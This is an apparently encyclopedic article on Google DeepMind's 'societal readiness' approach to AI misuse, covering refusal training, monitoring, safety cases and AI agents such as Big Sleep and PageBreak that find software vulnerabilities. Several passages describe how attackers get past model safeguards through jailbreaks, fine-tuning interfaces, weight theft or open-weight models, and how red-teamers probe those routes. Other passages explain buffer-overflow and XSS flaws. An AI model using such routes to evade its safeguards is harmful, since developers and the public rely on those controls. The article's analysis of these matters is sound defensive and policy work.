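# Hardening societal defenses with AI in Google DeepMind's misuse strategy

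## Societal readiness in Google DeepMind's plan against misuse

Societal readiness is Google DeepMind's name for using AI to harden society's defenses against people who use AI to cause harm. The idea is that if software has fewer flaws, health agencies notice outbreaks sooner and people can recognize scams, severe harm stays difficult even for someone with a dangerous AI model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) proposed it on April 2, 2025, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, means to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. By AGI they mean a system at least as good as the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that developers will build such systems by 2030.

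The plan exists because the usual way of making technology safe, releasing it in stages and fixing what goes wrong, does not suit every risk. Shah and colleagues endorse this approach for ordinary risks but reject it for severe harm, meaning an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact threshold to society, though a self-driving car crash falls below it and the permanent destruction of humanity is far above it. Developers have to prepare for such harm before they have clear evidence of the danger, and some of their preparations may turn out to be useless or even counterproductive.

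### The other measures against misuse

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Use includes modifying or deploying a system as well as asking it questions. The standard example is a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against the developer's intent, and from mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. A fourth area, structural risks, covers harm from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single one at fault.

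Societies already have ways of preventing attacks. Police intercept some, and the threat of prison deters others. Shah and colleagues worry that AI could weaken these protections by giving more people weapons expertise, helping them evade surveillance and replacing human accomplices. Institutions also take time to adapt, and AI is changing quickly. In April 2025, the researchers judged that existing models did not yet meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause severe harm, so the plan was a precaution.

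Most of it consists of ways to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands:

- In capability evaluations, testers give a model tasks that stand in for parts of an attack, to find out whether it could help someone cause severe harm.
- Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- Capability suppression goes further and tries to make the model unable to answer them.
- Monitoring uses automated classifiers and human reviewers to catch people who are trying to get at a dangerous capability, so that the developer can step in.
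- Access restrictions limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved purposes.
- Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stops thieves from taking a copy and stripping out its safeguards.

Whether the costlier measures are needed yet depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with existing tools. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks, sets several capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. Google calls them "Critical Capability Levels". A model reaches the one for cyberattacks when it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. Google measures that uplift against a baseline without generative AI, so the baseline does not rise as AI tools become common.

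Expected harm depends on the defenders as well as on the model. An attacker using the same model does less damage to a power company that has fixed its software. Shah and colleagues predict that thresholds will change over time, partly because society's infrastructure is adapting to AI, but they do not say how a developer would measure that adaptation.

### The text of Section 5.7

Societal readiness has its own short section, 5.7, after the measures that block access. It is the part of the plan that can still help once a bad actor has the capability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to make a model totally robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusal training, and that researchers dispute whether current suppression methods really remove knowledge. They also point out that if other developers skip the precautions, an adversary can switch to a less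 secure system.

The stated aim of societal readiness is to keep the resources and capabilities needed for severe harm "relatively high" despite AI assistance. The plan is to use the same AI capabilities that create the danger. For example, a model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's owner. Shah and colleagues hope this will shift the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent one. They list examples in three fields.

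The first biosecurity example is earlier and more credible detection of pandemics, which could come from EPIWATCH, a system that scans public data for signs of outbreaks, or from metagenomic sequencing of wastewater. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without targeting a particular organism, so analysts could notice fragments multiplying almost exponentially even if they come from an unknown pathogen. The second example is a system through which people could report infections in their community and track their own risk and suitable precautions while keeping their privacy.

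For cyber defense, Google DeepMind suggests working with companies that run critical national infrastructure, such as power utilities, to patch vulnerabilities, developing hardened software systems, and reducing false alarms in anomaly detection. Anomaly detection systems flag unusual activity that may be an attack, but they are of little use if false alarms have taught staff to ignore the alerts.

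The last field is information defense against scams and manipulation. Shah and colleagues propose anti-scam tools such as SynthID, Google's technology for watermarking and identifying AI-generated content, and anti-misinformation tools such as "community notes for the entire internet". Community notes are short corrections that users of the social network X can attach to a post.

Section 5.7 consists of seven examples in roughly 230 words, less than a page of a paper that runs to 145 pages, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*. The examples range from tools that already existed in 2025, EPIWATCH and SynthID, to "develop hardened software systems", which the software industry has been trying to do for decades. The section gives no owner, budget, target or measure of success for any of the seven. It also cites no research papers, although the sections on jailbreaks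 and monitoring cite dozens.

A reader could easily miss the idea of societal readiness. The abstract lists security, access restrictions, monitoring and model safety mitigations as measures against misuse, but not societal readiness. The caption of the overview figure also omits it. In the introduction, the three-step strategy against misuse refers to Sections 5.2 to 5.6 and 5.8, skipping Section 5.7, which covers societal readiness. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the paper, does not mention it either. The paper's longer "extended abstract" has two sentences on it, and the overview of safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) has one.

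In the extended abstract, Shah and colleagues write that readiness measures can help ensure that bad actors "would not be able to cause severe harm" even with access to dangerous capabilities. The goal in Section 5.7 is weaker: to keep severe harm difficult. Added difficulty might stop a lone amateur but barely slow a well-funded group. The examples fit this weaker goal better. Fewer false alarms at a power company, for instance, would make an intrusion harder to hide but would not rule one out.

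It is also unclear how readiness could add much to a safety case. Shah and colleagues propose checking the other measures by red-teaming, in which a team tries to break the safeguards as an attacker would. The attacks they list all target the model, through its ordinary interface, through its fine-tuning interface (which lets customers train it further) or by theft of its weights. They describe no comparable test of whether hospitals and utilities have fixed their software.

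The paper's coverage of readiness is thin partly because it is a research agenda focused on technical work that an AI developer can do. It sets governance aside, while calling it "equally if not more important". Readiness falls only partly within that scope, because Google can write a patch for a power company's software but the power company has to install it.

The later *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar gap. It lists two categories of mitigation, security and deployment, and readiness belongs to neither. The gap matters here because Google relies on something very like readiness when it decides how tightly to guard model weights. It recommends less security for models that reach the cyber threshold than for models that greatly accelerate AI research. Part of its reasoning is that, given "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation", the harm stricter levels would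 do to innovation likely outweighs their benefit. It makes a similar argument about manipulation, where it considers social defenses viable. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Google instead stresses how difficult some defenses are to build, but it recommends the same security level because the people who would gain the most uplift are unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

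So an expectation about society's defenses already helps to justify lighter protection for a dangerous model. Section 5.7 offers so little support for this idea that it seems a weak basis for reducing protection. Google's documentation has since changed slightly. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as a mitigation the Fairwind Program, which gives selected defenders early access to Google's cyber models. The report puts the program under "Trusted Access", so Google classes it as a way of controlling who uses a model.

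### A software bug from discovery to installed fix

Most practical work on readiness so far concerns software, which has its own vocabulary. A hypothetical bug is enough to introduce the terms.

Suppose a small open-source library, free code that other programs reuse, reads photo files. It sets aside 64 bytes of memory for each photo's caption. Its programmer assumed no caption would be longer and didn't write a check for the length. When the library opens a photo with a 200-byte caption, it writes the extra 136 bytes over whatever is next in memory.

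This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. Specifically, it is a memory safety failure, meaning that the program can read or write memory it should not touch. Some programming languages prevent this automatically, but C and C++ leave much of the checking to the programmer.

A security researcher finds the bug by fuzzing, which means running the library on many automatically generated photo files and watching for failures. The fuzzing tool has no built-in way to call this library, so the researcher first writes a fuzz harness, a small program that passes the generated files to it. The library crashes on a file with an overlong caption.

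A crash is only a nuisance, but an attacker who found the same bug might be able to craft a photo whose extra bytes take control of the program that opens it. That photo would be an exploit, an input that makes use of the vulnerability. If the attacker used it before a fix was publicly available, the vulnerability would be a zero-day. Companies sometimes use "zero-day" more loosely. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) apply it to previously unknown flaws that Google's AI tools have found, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

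The researcher privately tells the library's maintainer, the person responsible for the project. Maintainers are often volunteers, so few have time to write a full set of fuzz harnesses (Google, 2023). This one reads the report after work, reproduces the crash and writes a patch to remove the vulnerability, in this case a single line of code that rejects captions over 64 bytes. The flaw also gets a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone knows which bug is being discussed. For example, CVE-2022-3602 is a real flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

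The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the systems at risk. It is dangerous because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. Suppose a maintainer publishes a patch for a library, and a photo-sharing website installs it that night. A hospital has the same library inside the software of a medical scanner. The scanner's manufacturer has to notice the problem, then build and test a new version, and the hospital has to find a time when it can take the scanner out of use. The hospital's patch gap is eleven weeks.

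AI could help at several points in this story, but some people would benefit more than others. A better fuzz harness would have exposed the bug sooner, and an AI-written patch would have saved the maintainer an evening of work, but neither would have shortened the hospital's eleven weeks. Of the cyber examples in Section 5.7, the partnership with infrastructure companies comes closest to addressing that final period.

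### Google's software-defense programs

Google began putting AI to work on software defense before Shah and colleagues wrote about societal readiness. The main steps are:

- August 2023: Google reports its first tests of AI-written fuzz harnesses.
- January 2024: Google (2024) releases its framework for AI-assisted fuzzing as open source and describes early work on AI patching.
- November 2024: Google (2024) reports new vulnerabilities that it found with AI-written harnesses, shortly after Big Sleep (AI agents that search for vulnerabilities) found a flaw in the SQLite database engine.
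- October 2025: Kotsovinos and Flynn announce CodeMender (AI agents that write security patches).
- September 2026: Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, launches the Fairwind Program.

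## The argument that stronger defenses reduce misuse harm

Shah and colleagues do not spell out the reasoning behind Section 5.7. For software, it seems to run like this:

1. **AI lets defenders find weaknesses early**, before attackers use them. The sections on vulnerability-hunting agents and AI-written fuzz harnesses test this premise.
2. **Someone fixes the weaknesses.** The sections on AI-written patches and on removing whole classes of vulnerabilities test it.
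3. **The fixes reach the systems at risk.** The section on who fixes flaws and installs patches tests it.
4. **Attackers therefore gain less from the same AI** than they would against unprepared targets. The section on whether defense keeps pace with attack tests it.
5. **So severe harm stays costly**, even for someone with dangerous capabilities. This is the conclusion, and the sections on detection and on biology ask whether it holds outside software patching.

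The first three premises describe successive steps, each of which depends on the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders find 80% of the flaws attackers would use, maintainers fix 70% of those, and operators install half of the fixes. Only 28% of the dangerous flaws would then be gone from the systems that matter. Finding every flaw would raise that to 35%, while installing every fix would raise it to 56%. A much better bug-finding model may therefore add little if too few flaws are fixed or too few fixes are installed. Even the 28% figure overstates the defenders' success, because an attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain.

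There is also a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Suppose an attack on a water company costs $10 million without AI and $1 million with it, and hardening raises the second figure to $2 million. The attacker now gains less from AI, as premise 4 requires, but the attack still costs a fifth of what it would without AI. To keep severe harm as expensive to cause as it was before AI, defenders would have to cancel nearly all of the attacker's gain. Cost is a natural measure here because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's cyber risk modeling as a study of how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks.

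### Blocking access and lowering what access achieves

While most of Google DeepMind's plan tries to block access to dangerous capabilities, societal readiness tries to make them less useful to whoever has them. A toy model, in which all the figures are invented, helps to compare the two:

yearly harm = attempts × share that obtain the capability × share of those that succeed against the target × damage per success

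Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use AI for a serious cyberattack. One in five obtains a model that is capable enough and will cooperate. One in ten of those succeeds, and each successful attack causes $50 million of harm. That comes to 20 successful attacks and $1 billion of harm a year. Halving either the share who obtain such a model, from 20% to 10%, or the share of those who then succeed, from 10% to 5%, would leave 10 successful attacks and $500 million of harm.

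The two stop being equivalent once the 200 capable attackers get their models from different places. Suppose 80 of them jailbreak the developer's model, 10 run a stolen copy of it, 80 run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and 30 use a rival company's model. Better safeguards on the developer's service would affect only the 80 who jailbreak its model.

| Change | Capable attackers | Successful attacks | Yearly harm |
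|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | $1 billion |
| Developer halves jailbreaking of its own model | 160 | 16 | $800 million |
| Developer stops jailbreaking completely | 120 | 12 | $600 million |
| Defenders halve the success rate | 200 | 10 | $500 million |

With these numbers, flawless safeguards at one company prevent less harm than halving the success rate, and they prevent none if the 80 blocked attackers switch to the open-weight model. Nobody can enforce guardrails or watch for misuse when a model runs on the attacker's own hardware, a problem that the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* raises about cheap models such as DeepSeek's. Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its mitigations protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

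The toy model overstates the benefit of hardening, mainly because it uses average damage. Suppose that 18 of the 20 successful attackers are amateurs who do $10 million of damage each, and the other two are expert groups who do $410 million each. The total is still $1 billion. If hardening halves the number of successful attacks by stopping ten of the amateurs, harm falls by only $100 million, or 10%. Google DeepMind's plan is about severe harm, so the two expert groups are the ones that matter, and they are also the most likely to get past better defenses.

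The success rate will also change. If next year's model doubles it to 20%, halving it again only returns harm to its earlier level. Attackers also choose their targets, so a program that hardens large power companies may send some attackers to small ones. The success rate would then fall much less across the country than at the companies in the program.

### Societal adaptation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) applied the same reasoning more generally in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which predates Google DeepMind's paper. They observe that most strategies for managing AI risk try to affect which systems developers build and how those systems spread. They argue that this gets less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it holds back beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They propose adaptation as a complementary strategy, which means reducing the expected harm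 from a capability while taking its spread as given.

Adaptive measures can avoid, defend against or remedy harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defense stops the use from doing damage, and remedy limits the damage once it has begun. For an attack on a power grid, examples might be a credible threat of prosecution, patched control software, and a practiced procedure for restarting the grid by hand. The three types correspond fairly closely to three terms of the toy model: attempts, the share that succeed, and damage per success. The model's term for the share who obtain the capability has no matching type because adaptation takes that share as fixed.

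Section 5.7 looks lopsided under this scheme. Its cyber examples are nearly all defense. Early detection of pandemics is closer to remedy, since the outbreak has already begun by then. Nothing on the list is aimed at keeping a power company's customers supplied after a successful attack. Yet in the toy model, halving the damage per success would do as much good as either of the other halvings, and it would work against expert groups too.

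Societies mostly adapt after something has gone wrong. This works for fraud, where banks see thousands of small cases and adjust, but it works badly for severe harm, which may come without smaller incidents to learn from and may be impossible to remedy. This is why Shah and colleagues reject waiting for evidence. Adaptation may also cost more for some capabilities. Withholding a dangerous piece of virology from one model, for example, could be far cheaper than preparing every hospital for the consequences. Bernardi and colleagues can answer that they propose adaptation as a complement to controls on access, not a replacement. That seems right, but it does not justify a developer loosening its controls because it expects society to adapt.

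### Adaptation buffers

How much society can adapt depends on how much time it has. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, favors making the most of what she calls adaptation buffers. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with her, *Helen Toner*, define a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible. Toner is responding to an argument she finds common in AI safety circles, which holds that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that enough people would do so, and that governments must therefore stop the capability from spreading. She considers this unrealistic and potentially authoritarian.

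Defenders have a buffer because the first model to reach a given ability tends to be expensive and tightly controlled, and equivalent models get cheaper later. This lets defenders know roughly what attackers will be able to do before most attackers have the ability.

Part of the case for stronger societal defenses is that the alternative, preventing proliferation, is difficult. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then it was only "somewhat enforceable", and that was because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Copying a file of model weights is much easier than enriching uranium.

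Google's Fairwind Program is in effect an attempt to deliberately create a buffer by giving early access to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google DeepMind states on its *Fairwind Program* page that the aim is for them to build better defenses "before new threats arrive". Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that, in one such release, vetted defenders got the model about two weeks before paying users.

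Two weeks might be enough to find a flaw and write a patch, but it would not have helped the hospital in the photo-library example, which took eleven weeks to install one. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because paying users get a model with safeguards, and the danger begins later, when attackers get a similar model without them. But nobody knows that date in advance, because it depends on other companies, on thieves and on whoever next publishes open weights.

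The main weakness of relying on buffers is that defenders need a certain amount of time and have little control over how much they get. One of Shah and colleagues' own background assumptions makes this weakness more serious. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a runaway acceleration, leaving developers "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". Defenders' tools would improve in the same period, which might speed up finding and fixing flaws, but it would probably still take as long to test a medical scanner after an update or to find an afternoon when a hospital can do without it.

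A commenter on Toner's post asks why developers should not slow down instead, if they can coordinate at all. In practice, slowing down and strengthening defenses overlap. Access restrictions and security for model weights give defenders more time to prepare, even if those measures eventually fail. A capability that leaks after eighteen months does less harm than one that leaks after two, provided defenders use the extra sixteen. This seems to be the best explanation for why Google DeepMind's plan combines such measures with hardening societal defenses, though Shah and colleagues do not put it that way.

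### Society's defenses in a safety case

A developer that wants to count society's defenses as reducing misuse harm has to show that they work. A safety case is the natural place to do this, and Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse.

In an inability safety case, a developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, because it fails capability evaluations even after a serious effort to get it to succeed. Once a model does succeed, this argument no longer holds. The developer then needs to make a control safety case, accepting that the model is dangerous but arguing that mitigations such as refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions keep the danger tolerably low.

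Societal defenses could in principle be part of either an inability case or a control case. Shah and colleagues borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence, and it requires a system to be safe "for a given application in a given environment". That environment surely includes the state of the country's hospitals and power companies. In an inability case, better defenses would raise the skill an attack requires, so a model that counted as dangerous last year might not now. In a control case, they would be one more mitigation. Shah and colleagues never say what evidence would support either use.

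Evidence that stronger defenses reduce misuse harm would have to address the third term of the toy model, the share of capable attackers who succeed. A developer could collect it by extending the human uplift trials that Shah and colleagues describe, in which testers measure how well people do a difficult or dangerous task with an AI system's help. Skilled testers could use a model with no safeguards to attack two replicas of a power company's network, one from before a hardening program and one from after. The difference in their success would estimate the program's effect. The developer would then need to find out how many real companies resemble the second replica by asking operators what they have installed, rather than asking software makers what they have released. It would also have to repeat the test as networks change and attackers learn.

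The paper applies red-teaming only to the model, but the same procedure could test society's defenses. Red-teamers identify the assumptions a safety case depends on, look for situations where those assumptions fail, and then decide whether the case still holds. Shah and colleagues give the example of assuming that classifiers will notice a user asking about one step in making a biological weapon. An assumption about society's defenses, such as "most power companies install urgent patches within a month," would be just as testable. The paper's tests measure only how hard it is to obtain the capability. Shah and colleagues concede that researchers still need to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk, and for that they would largely need to know what happens when an attacker faces a real target.

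A harder problem is that the developer does not control the defenses its safety case depends on. Google can repair a faulty classifier the day a red team breaks it. But if its safety case assumes that utilities patch their software within a month, and a third of them fall behind, Google can only ask them to hurry or restrict its own model. Restricting the model would not prevent misuse of a copy that someone has already stolen.

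### What the Frontier Safety Framework counts

Version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 17, 2026, is the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. In announcing the previous version, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that Google reviews a safety case before externally releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. Under the framework, a safety case for misuse may consider, for example, how effective the mitigations are, how widely Google will deploy the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and how frequent and severe related incidents have been.

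Defenses outside the company are not among these examples. They could still count, because the list is open-ended and better-defended hospitals should eventually lead to fewer or milder incidents. But that evidence would be slow to arrive and ambiguous, since a year with few incidents might mean that the defenses are working or that nobody capable has tried. In a footnote to its examples of safeguards, Google refers readers to Section 5 of the 2025 paper, which includes the page on readiness. However, the safeguards Google names, such as user verification and jailbreak detection, all concern the model and its users. So do those in Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which divides its chapter on misuse safeguards between coverage evaluations and resistance to jailbreaks.

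Under the item about other companies' models, Google reasons that if a rival's model is just as capable and less protected, releasing its own adds little risk and is therefore easier to justify. This is reasonable as a statement about Google's own contribution. In the toy model, however, total harm is high in this situation and Google's safeguards can do least to reduce it, so hardening would be most valuable. The framework has no step at which a developer in that position would do more to help defenders.

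The framework explicitly credits outside defenses only in its recommendations on security for model weights, where it cites them as a reason against stricter protection at both the cyber and the manipulation thresholds. Adaptation is harder to rely on in cases of theft, because a thief gets the whole capability at once, possibly without anyone noticing, and defenders may lose the time they would have had to prepare. On the other hand, Google's own defenders would already have the model, and a government that stole it might well keep it to itself. Google recognizes the danger elsewhere in the framework, where it recommends stronger security for models that greatly accelerate AI research, partly because a theft could damage society's ability to adapt to powerful AI.

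Google publishes no measure of how much adaptation it expects or how fast. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version of the framework an improvement overall but criticizes it for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The criticism is strong here because a wrong guess about society's defenses would mostly harm people outside Google.

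## AI agents that search for vulnerabilities

In AI vulnerability discovery, a language model reads a program's code and uses tools to run it, looking for flaws much as a human security researcher would. The argument for societal readiness starts with this step. Google has worked on such systems since 2023, and they have found flaws that older methods missed. It is much less clear what share of the dangerous flaws they find.

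The older automated methods are rule-based scanning and fuzzing. Rule-based scanning, or static analysis, compares code with patterns written in advance, without running the program. In the photo-library example, a scanner might flag every place where the library copies data into a fixed amount of memory. That would catch the caption bug, but it would also flag many harmless lines whose length check is in code the rule doesn't cover. A fuzzer raises fewer false alarms because it reports actual crashes, but it might run for a long time before generating a photo with an overlong caption. An AI agent can read the code, notice that nothing limits the caption's length, and build one photo to test for the bug.

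Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, think precision is a significant reason fuzzing became more widely used than static analysis. When a fuzzer finds an input that crashes the program, the developer knows the bug is real. Glazunov and Brand wanted to keep that certainty while finding flaws that fuzzers can't reach.

### Project Naptime

Their system was Project Naptime, which they began in mid-2023 and described in June 2024. The name is a joke about researchers napping while the model does their job. They were partly responding to CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark on which language models had done badly. Meta's testers showed a model a whole source file and asked for an input that would crash the program. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning or trying anything first, and a human expert would probably struggle under those conditions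 too.

Glazunov and Brand gave the model four tools:

- A code browser shows the source of any function or variable, and every place where the program uses it.
- A Python tool runs short scripts, for calculations and for building precise inputs.
- A debugger runs the program on an input, pauses it at a chosen point and shows what is in memory. The researchers also built the program with AddressSanitizer, which makes memory errors easier to detect.
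- A reporting tool lets the model declare success or give up. When it declares success, a separate controller checks that the program really did crash.

The model reads some code, guesses where a flaw might be, builds an input to test the guess, runs the program, revises the guess based on the result, and repeats. Each attempt in the benchmark tests had at most 16 steps. The researchers had hoped that a model could pursue several hypotheses within one attempt, but this worked poorly, so they ran many separate attempts instead.

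On the benchmark's buffer-overflow tests, which involve writing past the end of a block of memory, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to a perfect 1.00, which is the basis for Google's claim of an "up to 20x" improvement. Some of the gain came from allowing twenty attempts. But twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt scored only 0.20, while a single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71, so most of the gain came from Naptime. On a harder set of memory tests, the same model scored 0.76, against a previous best of 0.24. Its score fell to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut that made some problems easy.

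These test programs were small, always contained a bug, and always let the model reach it through ordinary input. In real software, much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look, and there may be no bug to find. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still had to improve substantially before they would matter to researchers' daily work.

### The 2024 SQLite flaw

Later that year, Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Naptime into Big Sleep and tried it on real software. They made the task easier by using variant analysis, which starts from a previously fixed flaw and looks for similar ones elsewhere in the code. Attackers do this by hand, and Project Zero cites their continued success with variants of old bugs as a main motivation for the project. Starting from a known bug also gives a language model a much more specific task than looking for any flaw in a program.

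The target was the SQLite database engine. Google's researchers collected recent changes to its code and discarded the trivial ones. They gave the agent the developers' description of a change and the exact lines that differed, then asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite handles search conditions. The model first suggested that SQLite might mishandle some conditions when searching "virtual tables", whose contents the program computes or fetches on demand. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed a component missing from this copy of SQLite. It then searched the code for available virtual tables, picked one that generates a series of numbers, and wrote a query that crashed the program.

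SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 as a special value for the row's ID. The code for the number-series table did not account for the −1. It subtracted 1 and used the result, −2, as a position in a seven-item list, which has no such position. In the copy that the agent was testing, a debugging check detected the invalid position and stopped the program. Released versions omit that check, and Google's researchers found that they would instead write into memory just below the list, which an attacker could probably exploit.

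The model's first guess was only loosely related to the actual bug. It named different functions as the likely problem and was vague about what was wrong with them, and it explained the bug clearly only after the crash. Google's researchers note that human variant analysis often goes the same way. The example also shows why the ability to run code matters so much, since a report based on the first guess alone would have sent SQLite's developers to the wrong functions.

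Google reported the flaw in early October 2024. The developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release, so no ordinary users were at risk. Google Project Zero believes this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software.

SQLite's developers and outside researchers had fuzzed the program for years without finding the bug that the agent found, partly because of the setups they used. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, used a harness built without the number-series table. Another harness contained an older version of the function, from before the bug. A third setup could have reached the faulty code, but few people seemed to use it.

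Google's researchers then tried to rediscover the bug with that third setup. After checking that the fuzzer's starting examples contained the two necessary keywords, they ran it for 150 CPU-hours, about six days on a single processor core, without success. They also tried making the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary. It seemed that the fuzzer would find the bug quickly only if a starting example was already very close to the crashing query. Fuzzers usually build on inputs that reach new parts of the code, but reaching new code was a poor guide to this bug.

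This is decent evidence that the flaw was hard to find by fuzzing, though not that Big Sleep is better than fuzzing. The 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing were a modest effort, and the researchers admit that their fuzzer was poorly suited to a database language in which most random inputs are invalid. They also describe one successful run of the agent without saying how many runs failed or what all the runs cost. At the time, they thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably have been at least as effective.

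### The 2025 SQLite flaw

The 2024 flaw never reached users, so finding it could not show whether an agent can get ahead of a real attacker. Google says Big Sleep did so with its next well-known SQLite find, CVE-2025-6965. According to Google, attackers already knew of this flaw and were about to use it, and the company combined its intelligence about them with Big Sleep's search to find the flaw before they used it. Google's *A summer of security* and Joyce (2025), a *Cloud CISO Perspectives* newsletter by a vice president of Google's threat intelligence group, both present the case as a milestone for Big Sleep.

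If that account is right, finding this flaw is closer to what societal readiness needs than almost any count of bugs, because attackers were already interested in it. Most flaws that defenders find might never have interested an attacker. But the attackers found this one first, and intelligence about them presumably narrowed the defenders' search. A power company with no intelligence service of its own could not have started with that information.

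The case is also hard to check. iTnews put the claim in its headline, *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*, but Google declined to explain how it had foiled the exploit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the agent and the human analysts divided the work, or how close the attack was.

### From single finds to hundreds

In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities. They affected programs including the image-editing suite ImageMagick and the video software FFmpeg, whose volunteers later argued with Google over who should fix such flaws. Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, but that a human expert checked each report before Google sent it.

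Google's browser team used Big Sleep in 2025 to find bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code, and in early 2026 it built a new system around Gemini to search more of the browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one flaw the new system found, which had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Chrome runs the code that displays web pages inside a sandbox, so that a malicious page can't reach the rest of the computer. An attacker who had already taken over that code could have used the flaw to trick the browser into reading local files.

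The team improved the system by combining models from different developers and giving it a record of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and the full history of its code changes. Chrome's programmers write short files explaining which parts of the code should trust which others, and a separate "critic" agent uses these files to review the findings. The team also scans the same code more than once, because a model may find a flaw on one run and miss it on another.

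Big Sleep and the patching agent CodeMender also examine new changes to Chrome every 24 hours. In May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, one of them critical. Catching a flaw before release is especially valuable to defenders because attackers never get the chance to exploit it. Google Project Zero made the same argument about the 2024 SQLite flaw. However, the argument applies only to new code, and hospitals run mostly older software.

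Even the Chrome team still uses older methods alongside AI, such as fuzzing, which it finds especially effective for bugs that arise when distant parts of the browser interact.

### PageBreak

Google announced another agent, PageBreak, in September 2026, after starting it as a pilot in November 2025. The company uses it to search its own web applications, mainly for cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws. In an XSS flaw, a website mistakenly runs code supplied by an attacker, for instance in a comment or a web address. The visitor's browser treats the code as part of the trusted site, so the code may be able to read private data or act in the visitor's name.

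Google built PageBreak in two parts (Česáková, 2026, *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat*). An AI agent looks for ways an attacker might get code into a page. It passes each idea to a validator, a conventional program that tries the attack on a running application. For XSS, the validator inserts harmless JavaScript and tests whether a browser runs it. Google says this brings false alarms close to zero for the kinds of flaw the validator can check.

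PageBreak has found more than 500 cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws. One involved a script that other websites load from a Google domain. The server copied part of the requested web address into the script, then saved the result and reused it even when that part of the address was different. An altered script meant for one visitor could therefore have reached others.

Google found only two flaws when it ran PageBreak on applications built with its "high-assurance" web framework, according to *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞* (何, 2026). This suggests that the framework prevents most XSS flaws, although the strength of this evidence is unclear without knowing how many applications use the framework. 何 also reports that, according to Google, small companies would struggle to copy PageBreak because it relies on Google's single shared code repository and large internal scanning infrastructure.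 Many hospitals and utilities have neither, so Google would have to do much of this work for them or build a tool that needs less infrastructure.

### How to read counts of AI-found flaws

Other security teams have published much larger figures. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* and SecurityBrief US report that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has spent ten months running chains of AI agents that search source code. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, scanned thousands of open-source projects. Comparing the totals directly would be misleading because they count different things.

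| Search | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, first batch | 20 | Flaws the agent reproduced and a human expert checked |
| PageBreak | Over 500 | XSS flaws in Google's own applications, each confirmed by a working attack |
| Chrome 149 and 150 | 1,072 | Security bugs fixed, whoever or whatever found them |
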